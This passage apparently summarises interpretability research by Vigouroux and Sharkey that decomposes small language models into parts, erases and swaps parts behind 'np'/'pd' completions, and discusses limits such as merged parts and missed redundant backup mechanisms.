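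The lower compute requirement also allowed them to study a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They used two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 248 parts, some of which mattered for only one of the prompts. Removing the parts specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion with almost no effect on other text.

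Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of parts and swapped what the parts in each pair write, leaving what they read unchanged and adjusting the strengths. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is stronger evidence than the erasure because training had not optimized the parts for such a swap, and they say they tried only these two pairs. However, short memorized phrases are an easy case, and the model is only about the size of GPT-2 small.

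Narrow target data can also cause the method to merge parts that the full model uses separately. In the four-layer model, the numpy and pandas prompts yielded 77 parts, while the full decomposition marked 1,708 as active on the same two prompts. If two parts are always active together in the same proportion on the target text, nothing in the method favors keeping them separate.

Backup mechanisms are harder to handle, and they also affect the full decomposition. When either of two parts can produce the right answer alone, the method can mark one as unimportant and still pass its test, and the penalty on importance favours doing so. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number through two redundant attention layers, and their decomposition missed many of the attention parts. They found preliminary signs of the same omission in the CSS parts. Removing only the parts marked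 as important to make a model forget a fact could therefore leave a second copy of the fact intact.
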